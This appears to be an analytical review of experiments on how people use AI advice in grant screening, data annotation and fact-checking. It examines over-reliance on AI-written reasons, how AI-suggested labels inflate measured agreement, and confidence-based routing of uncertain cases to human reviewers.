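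Interviews and decision times are more informative. According to UMass' *The Explainable Edge for Subjective Evaluations?* (2024), a notice for a talk on the experiment, the interviews and mouse data indicated that screeners doubted their own judgement when the AI gave reasons for failing a submission on subjective criteria. The researchers interviewed only 11 people, all Solve staff. Screeners took about the same time per submission in every condition, so any time they spent reading the AI's reasons reduced the time they spent on the application. The newest version of the paper, which Wright (2026) quotes in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, describes this as "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

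### Whether following GPT-4 was right

The pass rates can't show that AI made screeners more rigorous, although Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making* presents the extra rejections as evidence that AI can be "a source of rigor". GPT-4 passed 42% of submissions because of where the researchers set its threshold, and unaided screeners passed 68%, so anyone who moved towards GPT-4's decisions would become stricter. A screener who copied GPT-4 on a random third of submissions and ignored it on the rest would pass 59%, whether its advice was good or useless. With a lower threshold, the same experiment might have made screeners more lenient.

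The control group gives some reason to distrust GPT-4's subjective verdicts. Unaided screeners passed 76% of the submissions GPT-4 failed on subjective criteria and 78% of those it recommended. If GPT-4 had been judging the same qualities by a stricter standard, screeners should have passed its rejects noticeably less often. Either it noticed weaknesses that screeners missed in two and a half minutes, or its subjective judgements had little to do with quality. The experiment used a 2024 model and one set of prompts, so a newer model might do better.

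To decide between these explanations, the researchers needed a standard other than the screeners' opinions. They had other Solve judges rate the submissions on four qualities, with each judge rating six. If screening works, the submissions that screeners pass should have higher ratings than those they fail. These are the differences in average rating, on a scale where typical scores were between 3 and 4:

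| Quality rated by the judges | No AI | Bare recommendation | With written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the challenge | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Innovativeness | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Feasibility | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Impact | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

Both kinds of AI assistance brought decisions closer to the judges' ratings, so following GPT-4 helped on average. According to the 2024 paper, recommendations without reasons led to better selections than recommendations with reasons, but those differences are well within the margin of error.

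The ratings don't show whether GPT-4 was right about subjective criteria, because they are opinions too and the table pools all 48 submissions. The improvement could come entirely from the 11 objective failures, since judges would probably rate a venture without a prototype low on feasibility.

In ESSEC Knowledge's later podcast *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*, Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, discusses GPT-4's mistaken recommendations to fail submissions that experts rated highly. Screeners overruled these recommendations 80% of the time when GPT-4 gave no reasons and 40% of the time when it did.

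By comparison, across all the submissions GPT-4 rejected, screeners overrode 40% of the rejections when they saw only the verdict and 35% when they also saw reasons. Screeners who saw only the verdict were twice as likely to override the rejection of a highly rated submission as that of a typical one, so they could tell good advice from bad. That ability almost disappeared among screeners who also saw written reasons. This is the best evidence in the study that the extra deference was over-reliance.

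Ayoubi doesn't report how many submissions the 80% and 40% are based on, or how often unaided screeners passed them. The number of submissions was probably small, because GPT-4 failed only 28 in total. If many of those had been among the judges' favourites, the rating differences in the table should have been clearly worse with reasons than without. Two or three unusual submissions could therefore account for much of the gap.

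The researchers' assessment of written reasons has become more negative over time. In the 2025 version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, AI recommendations improve on unaided screening with or without reasons, and adding reasons makes screeners follow the recommendations more often without improving the quality of their decisions. In the version that Wright quotes, only recommendations without reasons improve decisions, and reasons led screeners to reject substantially more submissions that the expert panel would have advanced. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's account of the same version, adds that the panel had four members and that reasons also led screeners to pass fewer submissions that the experts would have rejected.

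The added rejections do more harm than good in early screening if losing a strong candidate is worse than spending reviewers' time on a weak one, as the "la Caixa" Foundation argued about grants. They could be useful in checks for fraud or product defects, where missing a problem can do a lot of harm.

Another experiment supports the same conclusion, but more weakly than first reported. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes work by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues in which people caught 16.2% of an AI's mistakes when it gave a fluent explanation, and 37.5% when it gave only its estimated chance of being right. In their revised analysis, the differences between the four kinds of support they tested were not statistically significant (p = 0.055), and they dropped the word "persuasion" from the paper.

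The 2024 paper doesn't show whether GPT-4's recommendations alone would have matched the judges' ratings better than the screeners' decisions did. It compares only the three groups of human decisions, although the experiment's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their plans in advance, mentions evaluation by AI alone.

### The tool Solve built

Solve went on to use AI for real decisions in 2025. The tool it developed with Harvard Business School and the University of Washington gives each application a "passing probability" and sorts it into "Pass", "Fail" or "To Review", according to MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?*. Staff have to decide only the "To Review" cases, though Solve also describes double-checking and triple-checking the AI's work.

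The tool routes applications by confidence, whereas in the experiment a person decided on every submission. A good application that gets a confident "Fail" from the tool will reach a reviewer only if those extra checks catch it.

Solve received more than 2,900 applications that year. MIT Solve's *Generative AI for Philanthropic Workflows* estimates that reviewing them all by hand would have taken over 190 hours, or about four minutes each, and reports that the tool halved screening time while maintaining quality. That is a saving of roughly 95 hours. Boussioux acknowledges in the Foster School of Business's *AI in the Driver's Seat?* that AI recommendations saved no time in the experiment. Solve's saving probably comes from applications that staff no longer have to decide on.

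How safe this is depends on what the passing probability measures. In the experiment, the researchers warned that GPT-4's percentages were not true probabilities and that the 75% threshold was somewhat arbitrary. Solve says it trained and tested the 2025 tool extensively, which may have made its scores more reliable. The tool would be safest if it failed applications automatically only on objective criteria. Wagh and Hanna say in *The Future of Grant Making*, an article on Solve's website, that the AI was most reliable on basic requirements of that kind. Solve justifies automating the first round partly by describing that round's decisions as "relatively objective", but in the experiment 17 of GPT-4's 28 failures were on subjective criteria.

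MIT Solve says that AI assistance brought decisions closer to experts' evaluations and helped novices most. It also warns that persuasive AI-written reasons may lead reviewers to dismiss unconventional ideas with high potential. That is a fair reading of the experiment, but removing the reasons would protect only the applications that people still review. If the AI rates unusual ideas too low, an automatic "Fail" can eliminate one without human review.

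### A Spanish trial with no money at stake

Spain's innovation agency, CDTI, funds young technology companies through its Neotec programme, but its technical staff had trouble judging the companies' likely social impact. Apolitical, a network for public servants, describes a "shadow experiment" that CDTI ran with the Innovation Growth Lab and an academic from Humboldt University to test AI assistance. Legal restrictions prevented CDTI from randomising the official process, so evaluators assessed applications from the 2025 round with AI assistance only after CDTI had made its funding decisions. The experiment therefore didn't affect any applicant.

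One model predicted a numerical score for social impact, and Google's Gemini wrote a justification based on the anonymised proposal. The evaluators were CDTI technical staff, volunteers from elsewhere in the agency and outside specialists in social impact. All three groups found impact very hard to predict, but the AI's information produced small, consistent improvements.

The Neotec trial's standard was more ambitious than Solve's because it concerned a venture's future effects rather than experts' opinion of its application. But companies that applied in 2025 have had little time to affect society, so the reported gain probably relies on an earlier proxy for impact. The evaluators' answers also did not affect any grants, which protected applicants from the AI's mistakes. Because the evaluators knew this, they may have been more willing to accept the AI's score, or less careful in checking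 it, than they would be in a real grant decision.

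## Annotators who are shown an AI's suggested label

When a screener at Solve adopted GPT-4's verdict, that decision affected only one application. Annotators label text, images or video according to a set of instructions, and other people go on using those labels. Researchers count them to describe what a collection of texts contains, train models on them and grade AI systems against them. Many annotators now start from labels that an AI has filled in, because correcting a draft seems quicker than starting from nothing.

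### Themes in community conversations

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how seeing an AI's suggested labels affects annotators on a subjective task, and preregistered their hypotheses. They used 200 quotes from group conversations about the pandemic and vaccine decisions, held in New York in 2022. Crowdworkers read each quote and ticked any of 20 themes that applied, such as "Not wanting to get the virus". Five people labelled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

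A control group worked without help. Three other groups saw the themes GPT-4 had picked, either as a list of suggested tags, as the same list with a note that it came from an AI, or as answers already highlighted on the form. Schroeder and colleagues also tested the plain list with tags from Meta's Llama 3.1, and repeated the control and plain-list conditions on 200 quotes from conversations in Boston.

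The figures below come from the preprint, which reports 410 annotators. The conference version by Schroeder and colleagues reports 350. The design needs exactly 350 people, since seven groups each labelled 200 quotes, with five labels per quote and 20 quotes per person. The higher number may include people who took over unfinished tasks.

The suggestions had a very large effect on the New York quotes. This is the share of GPT-4's tags that the annotators also chose:

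| Votes a tag needed | No suggestions | Shown GPT-4's tags |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| 5 of 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

A majority vote exaggerates how far individuals moved, because a moderate influence on each of five annotators can give many more tags the three votes they need. The three rows imply that an average annotator chose between 30% and 54% of GPT-4's tags unaided and between 65% and 78% after seeing them, which is still a big shift. Telling annotators that the tags came from an AI made little difference.

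The mix of labels also changed. Unaided annotators found the theme "Basing decisions on data" in four of the 200 quotes, making it the rarest of the personal motives for getting vaccinated. Annotators who saw GPT-4's list found it in 19, which tied it for second place. A health department would draw different conclusions about what persuades people depending on which results it read. Nobody can say which count is right, because there are no verified labels to check them against. GPT-4's list may have included real examples of the theme that tired crowdworkers missed, or GPT-4 may apply the label more loosely.

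Schroeder and colleagues expected GPT-4's suggested tags to save time, but annotators averaged 66 to 79 seconds per quote with them and 54 seconds without. Some of the extra time went on a question about how helpful the tags were. Annotators who saw suggestions reported more confidence in their answers, but they failed simple comprehension checks about as often as everyone else (11.6% overall), so their confidence doesn't seem to reflect a better understanding of the task. However, the checks used quotes on which nearly everybody agreed, so they would have detected only serious misunderstandings.

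### How assisted labels flatter the AI

The most important result is that AI models scored much higher when graded against labels that their own suggestions had influenced. Schroeder and colleagues used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the AI's labels that people also gave with the share of people's labels that the AI also gave. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the majority labels of unaided annotators, and the same output scored 0.79 against the majority labels of annotators who had seen its tags. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same comparison.

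The arithmetic is simple. Suppose unaided people match an AI on 60 of 100 items. Shown its labels, they adopt them in half of the other 40 cases. Measured agreement is now 60 + 20, or 80%, though the AI is no better than before. In general, if a is unaided agreement and d is the rate at which people adopt the AI's label when they would have disagreed:

measured agreement = a + d × (1 − a)

With two equally common labels, kappa rises from 0.2 to 0.6. It also rises, though by less, when raters change their votes after reading an AI's reasons, as some did in the MT-Bench study.

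Showing annotators the AI's label raises measured agreement most for weak systems, because annotators would otherwise disagree with them more often. If one AI matches annotators' independent labels on 60% of items and another matches them on 80%, and annotators adopt half of the conflicting labels from each, measured agreement rises to 80% and 90%, which halves the gap between the two systems.

Showing annotators one AI's suggested labels distorts its comparison with a second AI even more if they don't see the second AI's labels. Suppose that on two-way items the first AI matches unaided annotators 60% of the time and the second 70%, and that the two AIs' disagreements with annotators are unrelated. If annotators who see the first AI's suggestions switch to its label on 20 of 100 items, its agreement rises to 80%. The second AI matched the original label on 14 of those 20 items but matches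 the new label on only six, so its agreement falls to 62%. The first AI now scores 18 points higher than the second, even though it matched unaided annotators less often.

Agreement between humans, the benchmark for AI-human agreement, also rises when annotators see the AI's label. If two people each match an AI on 60% of two-way items, independently of each other, they agree with one another on 52%. If each matches it on 80%, that rises to 68%. A research team that checks only whether its annotators agree could mistake this increase for a sign that its instructions had become clearer.

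### Emissions figures, where there is a right answer

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) used a task with known correct answers. They showed 2,784 crowdworkers ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and asked whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written these figures themselves, so they controlled which were wrong. They scored each person on the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

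The experiment randomly varied three features of the task. Half of the participants had to type the correct value whenever they rejected a figure, while the rest only had to reject it. The first three figures were either all correct or all incorrect. Half of the participants could win a 75p bonus, on top of a £1.95 fee, if they finished in the most accurate tenth.

Having to type a correction made people reject fewer figures, both wrong and right. Beck and colleagues stress the missed errors in their abstract, and one would expect these from people avoiding extra work. But accuracy was slightly higher with the extra step (68% against 66%), and a statistical model that adjusted for other differences between participants found no change. The extra step still matters where a missed error is worse than a false alarm, and Beck and colleagues sensibly suggest having one group flag errors and another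 correct them.

The accuracy of the first three figures made no difference to how people treated the other seven. The bonus made no difference either, but 75p for one person in ten is a weak test of financial incentives.

Participants' attitudes to AI mattered more than anything the researchers varied. About 1,230 participants had answered a survey about AI and automation a week earlier. Those with negative views of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, while those with positive views accepted more wrong figures. Beck and colleagues present this as a main finding, but it depends heavily on how bad their simulated AI was. With four wrong figures in seven, suspicion was bound to improve accuracy, since someone who rejected everything without looking would have scored 57% and someone who accepted everything 43%.

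A hypothetical example shows how easily that could reverse. Suppose a sceptic catches 75% of errors but also rejects 30% of correct figures, while an enthusiast catches 60% of errors and rejects 20% of correct figures. On Beck and colleagues' mix of correct and incorrect figures, the sceptic would judge 73% correctly and the enthusiast 69%. If only one figure in 20 were wrong, the enthusiast would do better, with 79% to the sceptic's 70%. The experiment is therefore good evidence that attitudes affect how often people overrule an AI, but poor evidence that sceptics are better at checking an accurate one.

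Whether people caught an error depended mostly on how visible it was. They spotted 82% of misspelt numbers and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong row or year, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. In one difficult table, only 21% of people accepted the AI's figure, even though it was right. That looks more like confusion about emissions accounting than trust in a machine.

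Schroeder and colleagues had a control group but no answer key, so they could show that people deferred to the AI but not that the labels got worse. Beck and colleagues could count every accepted error, but nobody in their experiment worked without the AI's figures, and some participants would surely have made the same mistakes alone. The size of the effect may well differ between subjective and objective tasks, but we can't tell by how much from these experiments because they differ in nearly every other way too.

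### Experts move too

Experts might insist on their own reading of a stranger's remark, which crowdworkers have little reason to do. Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Effect*, ran an early test of this with four specialists in international policy, who used a set of 20 topics to label paragraphs from interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert labelled one interview alone and another with GPT-4's labels on screen.

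Kappa between expert and AI averaged 0.44 on the interviews the experts labelled alone and 0.72 on those where they saw the AI's suggestions. If chance agreement was about the same in both conditions, about half of the disagreements disappeared, close to the rate in the worked example. Kappa rose in all four interviews, by between 0.09 and 0.48, so the direction is hard to doubt, but with four people and four documents the average could easily be off.

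Speed more than doubled, from an average of 96 words a minute to 225. These averages leave out one expert whose work was interrupted and who was slightly slower with the AI's help. Including that expert would cut the gain from 133% to about 64%.

In an earlier stage, the experts had drawn up the list of topics themselves. GPT-4's list missed five of the 20 topics they settled on, including policing and surveillance, which the experts insisted on keeping. The two experts who had seen GPT-4's list mostly merged or deleted its topics instead of adding new ones. A missing topic is harder for a reviewer to correct than a wrong label, because nothing on the screen prompts the reviewer to think of it.

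Some of the same team ran a follow-up on school improvement plans. Akter, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research*, had six analysts label 12 plans under three conditions:

| | Alone | Shown the AI's labels | Shown them with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 55% | 73% | 71% |
| Agreement between analysts (kappa) | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
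| Words per minute | 74 | 71 | 90 |

Warning analysts that AI suggestions could anchor their judgement, and asking them to be sceptical, barely changed their agreement with the AI. The faster pace in the last column may be due to practice, since the analysts went through the conditions in column order. Agreement between analysts rose alongside agreement with the AI, as expected from the arithmetic.

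Expertise didn't stop people moving towards the AI's answer in either study, but neither study compared experts with novices on the same material, so experts may still move less, as they seemed to at Solve. Experts are probably most open to suggestion on hard items. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that experts agreed with each other on 93% of texts that several language models labelled alike, but on only 60% of texts the models labelled differently. People who are unsure of their answer are also more likely to change it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale cut the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 42%. At that rate, someone who switches half the time at a confidence of three would switch about a quarter of the time at five.

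### Which disagreements disappear

Some disagreement between annotators is worth removing because it is uninformative, such as a one-second difference in where two people mark the end of a fight in a video. But a researcher may want to know if one of them labels it a fight and the other labels it horseplay.

In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2025) tried to separate the two with a pilot study, presented at a 2026 workshop. Eighteen volunteers each labelled ten clips of surveillance-style footage, marking where events began and ended, what they were, and whether they were normal or abnormal. For half of the clips, a small vision model had already proposed segments and labels.

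The proposals cut labelling time by 23% and raised a chance-corrected measure of agreement between annotators from 0.62 to 0.67. Annotators converged mostly on timing. The spread in where they marked the end of an event fell by about 40%, while the variety of labels, measured by entropy (zero when everyone uses the same label and higher as they spread across several), hardly changed, from 1.18 to 1.17. Annotators changed the label on half of the proposed segments and left only 24% untouched.

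These results are more encouraging than those of Schroeder and colleagues, and the heavy editing suggests that people treated the proposals as rough drafts. But entropy measures only how varied the labels are, not which labels people chose. With two possible labels, if 70% were "normal" without help and 30% were with it, entropy would be identical even though the majority label had changed. Annotators also deleted none of the proposed segments, so every event the model proposed remained in some form. Gutiérrez and colleagues say the study is too small to rule out subtler influence.

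Organisers of translation contests pay people to mark errors in machine translations and then score each translation from 0 to 100. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) hired 21 professional translators and had a GPT-4-based system mark likely errors in advance. They set the system to mark too much because they expected deleting a false alarm to be quicker than finding a missed error.

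Translators working alone marked 0.45 errors per passage. When they edited the AI's marks instead, they finished with 1.63, close to the 1.51 the AI had marked, and the scores they gave fell from 82 to 77. Either the unaided translators missed many errors or the assisted ones kept false marks from the AI. Some of the extra errors were probably real, because the assisted scores correlated better with a separate, more thorough expert evaluation of the same translations. The correlation between pairs of translators' scores was also higher with the AI's marks, at 0.53 compared with 0.38 without them.

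Zouhar and colleagues tested whether translators were still reading the text by planting nonsense in some passages and leaving it unmarked. Translators with AI help marked the nonsense 71% of the time, compared with 56% for those without it, so they were not checking only what the AI had flagged. However, translators with AI help scored the version with nonsense lower than the original in only 76% of cases, compared with 86% for translators working alone. After seeing one of these passages, they accepted 73% of the AI's marks in the next document, down from 84%, which suggests that people adjust when they notice an AI's mistake.

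In one result that fits the example of the two rival AIs, both the marking system alone and the translators who edited its marks ranked a translation system based on GPT-4 first. Zouhar and colleagues treat this as a bias towards systems built on the same model as the marking system, though the GPT-4 system may have been the best. They suggest using different models to mark the errors, and advise against using assisted labels to evaluate automatic error-markers.

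### Whether following the AI is a mistake

Most of these researchers call what they found anchoring or bias, but the economist Jason Collins thinks those terms are often wrong. In *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* (Collins, 2025), he criticizes an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), in which people predicted whether students would pass a course. The researchers told participants that the AI was 85% accurate and chose practice examples on which it was that accurate. In the test, the AI was right 58.3% of the time, partly because the researchers had reversed some of its predictions.

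People duly followed the AI into errors. But they had good reason to. For a yes-or-no question on which a person and an AI disagree, and whose errors are unrelated, exactly one of them is right:

chance that it is the AI = q(1 − p) / [q(1 − p) + p(1 − q)]

Here q is how often the AI is right and p is how often the person is. Someone who is right 60% of the time and believes the AI is right 85% of the time should give the AI a 79% chance of being right when they disagree. At the AI's true accuracy of 58.3%, that chance is 48%, so the participants' error was to believe what the experimenters told them about the AI's accuracy.

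Collins adds that every change that made people follow bad advice less also made them follow good advice less, so accuracy hardly moved. He cites a 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, in which people working with an AI usually did worse than the better of the two did alone. When the AI is better than the person, people are presumably overruling it too often. Collins thinks too little deference is the more common problem.

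Some findings that researchers classify as over-reliance look different when compared with the accuracy of people working alone. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that seeing an AI's top two answers raised people's accuracy by 17 points on questions the AI got right, and by a statistically insignificant five points on questions it got wrong. Participants adopted many of the wrong answers, but they were no less accurate on those questions than people working alone.

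Collins is right that following a more accurate adviser is reasonable, and that an experimenter who misleads people about the AI can't call them irrational for believing it. But his argument applies only when there is a right answer and some reason to think the AI is more likely to give it. The people labelling vaccine conversations had neither. GPT-4's interpretation of a theme was one more opinion, and all five annotators saw the same one.

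When annotators defer to the AI's suggested labels, even for good reason, their labels are no longer a good measure of the AI. An annotator who copies every suggestion agrees with the AI 100% of the time, however accurate it is.

### Judging first and seeing the AI afterwards

The obvious remedy is to record a person's own label before revealing the AI's. Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) did this in *WhoSaidIt*, at the language-learning company Duolingo, and cited the experiments by Choi's and Schroeder's teams as the reason. Their annotators decided what short sentences in 11 languages reveal about the speaker, for example that "My wife is smart" comes from an adult. An annotator labelled the sentences first. A senior expert then compared a selection of the labels with a model's, and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it.

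With this order, the AI can still catch what annotators miss. Gao and colleagues compared the company's older, hand-made labels with the revised ones. The labels annotators had applied were rarely wrong, but for many attributes annotators had missed about half of the sentences that qualified. The models caught some of these. The comparison concentrated on sentences where model and annotator had disagreed, so it overstates how often annotators missed a label. *JuICE* (2026), a benchmark of cultural errors in chatbot answers, uses a similar order. Two native speakers and two AI models mark errors separately, and then both speakers check the models' findings.

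Order affects people's ratings even when they eventually see everything. In *First Impressions* (2026), an AI-written summary swayed ratings more when people read it before other users' reviews than after, whereas the reviews had the same influence in either position.

Judging first makes reviewers less accurate if the AI is good. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's findings along with each image, while others had to record their own first and could revise them after seeing the AI's. Those who judged first agreed less with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their answers. They also found the AI less useful. Since the AI was more accurate than the radiologists, ignoring it was often a mistake. Even so, the radiologists who saw its findings at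 the start were only slightly more accurate, because they adopted its errors too.

The cost in time is less clear. Gao and colleagues don't give one. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators needed about 50% longer to label the emotions in short texts from scratch than to check a model's labels, and the researchers went back to checking. Fogliato and colleagues expected the extra step to slow the radiologists down and found that it didn't. How much time an organisation gives up depends on how much the AI's labels were saving, and in the experiments above that varied enormously:

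| Task | Change in time when people saw the AI's labels first |
|---|---|
| Topics in policy interviews (Choi and colleagues) | −57% |
| Events in video (Gutiérrez and colleagues) | −23% |
| Errors in translations (Zouhar and colleagues) | −10% |
| Topics in school plans (Akter and colleagues) | +4% |
| Themes in conversations (Schroeder and colleagues) | +22% to +45% |

If showing annotators the AI's labels saves time, an organisation can keep nearly all of that saving by hiding the labels on only a random sample of items. Suppose it has 10,000 items, and labelling takes 50% longer when the AI's labels are hidden. Hiding them on 400 items adds 2% to the total time and is enough to estimate the AI's true agreement with people to within about five percentage points. If that agreement is 60% and agreement on the other 9,600 items is 80%, annotators are adopting the AI's label in half of the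 cases where they would have disagreed with it.

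## Fact-checkers who receive the cases the AI is unsure of

Annotators who correct an AI's labels have to look at every item, including the many that the AI got right. Routing by confidence saves effort by having people label only the items on which the AI's confidence is low. Google DeepMind tested this method on fact-checking, where labels can be scored against correct answers, using an AI that was already more accurate than the average participant.

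### Fifty runs, one label

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical sentence states that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilisers for algae. Three specially trained raters judged whether each sentence was "accurate" or "inaccurate", and the majority verdict was treated as correct.

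The AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the team had trained on human demonstrations. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations as evidence, wrote out its reasoning about each claim and gave a verdict. A sentence counted as accurate only if all its claims were accurate.

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so the researchers ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence. A program discarded runs with formatting errors, which left 33 on average. The most common verdict among these became the AI's label, and the share of runs with that verdict became its confidence. The researchers sent sentences with a confidence of 0.62 or lower to people and kept the AI's label for the rest. For example, if the verdict was "accurate" in 20 of 33 runs, the confidence would be 0.61 and the sentence would go to people.

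This score measures only how consistent the model's answers are, so if the model makes the same mistake in every run, its confidence is 1 and nobody reviews the sentence. On the sentences tested, though, the scores were fairly well calibrated, meaning the model was right about as often as its confidence implied.

### What routing added

In the first wave of the experiment, 475 people from the recruitment platform Prolific rated the sentences without help from the AI. They could search the web, but the researchers had not chosen them for skill at fact-checking. Each sentence received between five and six ratings on average.

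| Who decides | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| One rater | 75.1% |
| Majority of raters | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| Majority of raters at or below 0.62, AI above it | 89.3% |

The combination beat the AI even though people were less accurate overall, because only their accuracy on the routed sentences counts:

gain = share of items routed × (people's accuracy on them − AI's accuracy on them)

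The AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower on 280 sentences (14.6% of the total). On those, the majority of raters was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the raters' majority label instead of the AI's on these sentences would raise overall accuracy by about 1.6 points (14.6% × 10.8 points), or 30 more correct labels.

The method worked because the AI's accuracy fell much further than people's on the 280 sentences where its confidence was low. The AI also made nearly half of its mistakes on those sentences, about 111 of 236. The other 125 or so were on sentences that no person saw.

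Sending people more sentences would not have helped, because the best threshold is the point where people and the AI are equally accurate. Above 0.62, the AI tended to be right more often than the raters, so each further group of sentences sent to them reduced the gain, which had disappeared by a threshold of about 0.74.

Jain and colleagues found that threshold using the same 1,918 sentences on which they measured the gain, so the result looks somewhat better than it would on new sentences. They acknowledge this. Even if they had fixed the threshold in advance, a result based on 280 routed sentences would have a margin of error of about a point either way.

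### Nine kinds of help

The AI had already searched the web for every sentence, so its work might help the raters even where its verdicts were poor. To test this, Jain and colleagues ran ten parallel experiments with about 72 different people in each. One group worked unaided. The others saw one of nine selections from the AI's output:

- One group saw only the search results.
- One saw the search results and the quotations that the AI had selected as evidence.
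- Six saw different combinations of the AI's reasons, verdict and confidence, some with the evidence and some without.
- One saw two complete fact-checks, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not.

The instructions warned raters that the AI could be wrong. The following figures are for individual raters on the 280 routed sentences:

| What raters saw | AI right | AI wrong | All 280 |
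|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, evidence, reasons and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row and the AI's accuracy of 60.5%. (One of the study's graphs puts the unaided group at 69.3% overall, but the split between right and wrong verdicts fits 67.3%.)

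Showing raters the AI's verdict and its reasons made them far more accurate when the AI was right and far less accurate when it was wrong. Over-reliance was statistically significant when the verdict came with reasons or a confidence score. Showing a verdict alone, or reasons without a verdict, also lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong, but those drops could be due to chance.

Raters were selective in following the AI. Among those who would otherwise have disagreed with it, about half adopted its verdict when it was right and about a quarter when it was wrong. But they had more correct answers to lose than errors to fix. On the 280 sentences, a typical unaided rater would disagree with a correct AI about 49 times and with a mistaken one about 68 times. Adopting half of the good advice fixes about 25 errors, and adopting a quarter of the bad advice creates about 18.

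Showing the evidence without the verdict fixed fewer errors, about 14, but created none that the researchers could detect. The sources an AI finds can still be useful when it draws the wrong conclusion from them. The slight improvement on cases the AI got wrong, from 61.5% to 64.0%, is within the margin of error, so the true effect could also be a loss of several points.

The overall benefit of evidence is also less certain than it looks. Evidence was the only kind of help that significantly improved on working unaided (p = 0.023), but with nine comparisons, there is a nearly one in five chance that at least one would look this strong by luck. Evidence did significantly better than two other kinds of help, the opposed arguments and the verdict with confidence, but not significantly better than the rest.

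Seeing the opposed arguments made no statistically significant difference to raters' accuracy compared with working unaided, whether the AI's own verdict was right or wrong. Raters who saw them were right 64.9% of the time. Jain and colleagues note that people may have ignored this display because it had twice as much text as the next longest, and that nobody had trained the model to argue both sides. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reported a similar result in *Confirmation Bias*, from a preliminary experiment on difficult two-choice questions. People who could chat with GPT-3.5 and also read its arguments for both answers scored 73%, compared with 75% for GPT-3.5 alone.

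The best display depends on how often the AI is right. If people always responded as they did here, showing them the AI's reasons and verdict would beat showing only the evidence once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. But above about 76%, the AI alone would be more accurate than either group of raters, so an organisation should ask people and show them everything only in the narrow range between those two figures. In the experiments, some of the fuller displays helped more than evidence alone on sentences where the AI was more confident, but using them there did not improve the combined system.

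### Research after seeing the verdict

Evidence may affect people differently once they know which answer the AI prefers. In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave each of 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions on surgery, contract law, the law of evidence and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first gave their own estimate, read GPT-4's answer, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. The researchers had told them that GPT-4 was usually but not always right.

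Doing research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, although their confidence rose less than when it was right. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI and took this as support. Participants' final answers were correct for 73–74% of the questions, while accepting every answer from GPT-4 would have scored 75%.

Half of the participants also received six questions that GPT-4 had written to guide their research into its answer. These questions did not improve their accuracy. Where GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts thought that only 39% of its questions would lead a non-expert towards the right one.

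Recchia and colleagues had no group that did the research without seeing a verdict, so their experiment can't show that the verdict caused the problem. The questions were also very hard for people without training. Still, the experiment makes the DeepMind result on evidence more believable, because raters who see only quotations have no AI answer to confirm. It also suggests that recording people's own answers first, as was done here, offers limited protection if they then do all their research with the AI's answer in mind.

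### How much of the 91.3% came from practice

Jain and colleagues repeated the evidence condition with 264 people to get enough ratings per sentence for a majority vote. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time on the 280 routed sentences, and the majority was right 84.5% of the time. Putting the majority's labels into the combined system raised its accuracy to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% for unaided raters and 87.7% for the AI alone.

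The two-point improvement over unaided raters can't all be credited to the evidence. The unaided raters' 89.3% comes from the first wave, when the task was new to everyone. The evidence group came later, and people from every earlier experiment could join it.

A third wave shows how much this could matter. Four groups from the same pool worked in parallel, each rating all 1,918 sentences between them. Unaided individuals were now right 82.7% of the time over the whole set, up from 75.1% in the first wave. These are the results when the majority's labels replaced the AI's on the 280 routed sentences:

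| What raters saw in the third wave | Accuracy of the combined system |
|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 90.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 90.5% |
| Search results, evidence, reasons and verdict | 89.3% |
| All of these and the AI's confidence | 88.9% |

Unaided raters reached 90.3% with fewer ratings per sentence than in the first wave. Practice could therefore account for half or more of the improvement from 89.3% to 91.3%.

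For these more practised raters, evidence made no detectable difference. The full display with the AI's confidence lowered their individual accuracy on the routed sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. This is the same pattern as before, but skilled raters make fewer mistakes for the AI to fix and give more correct answers for it to overturn.
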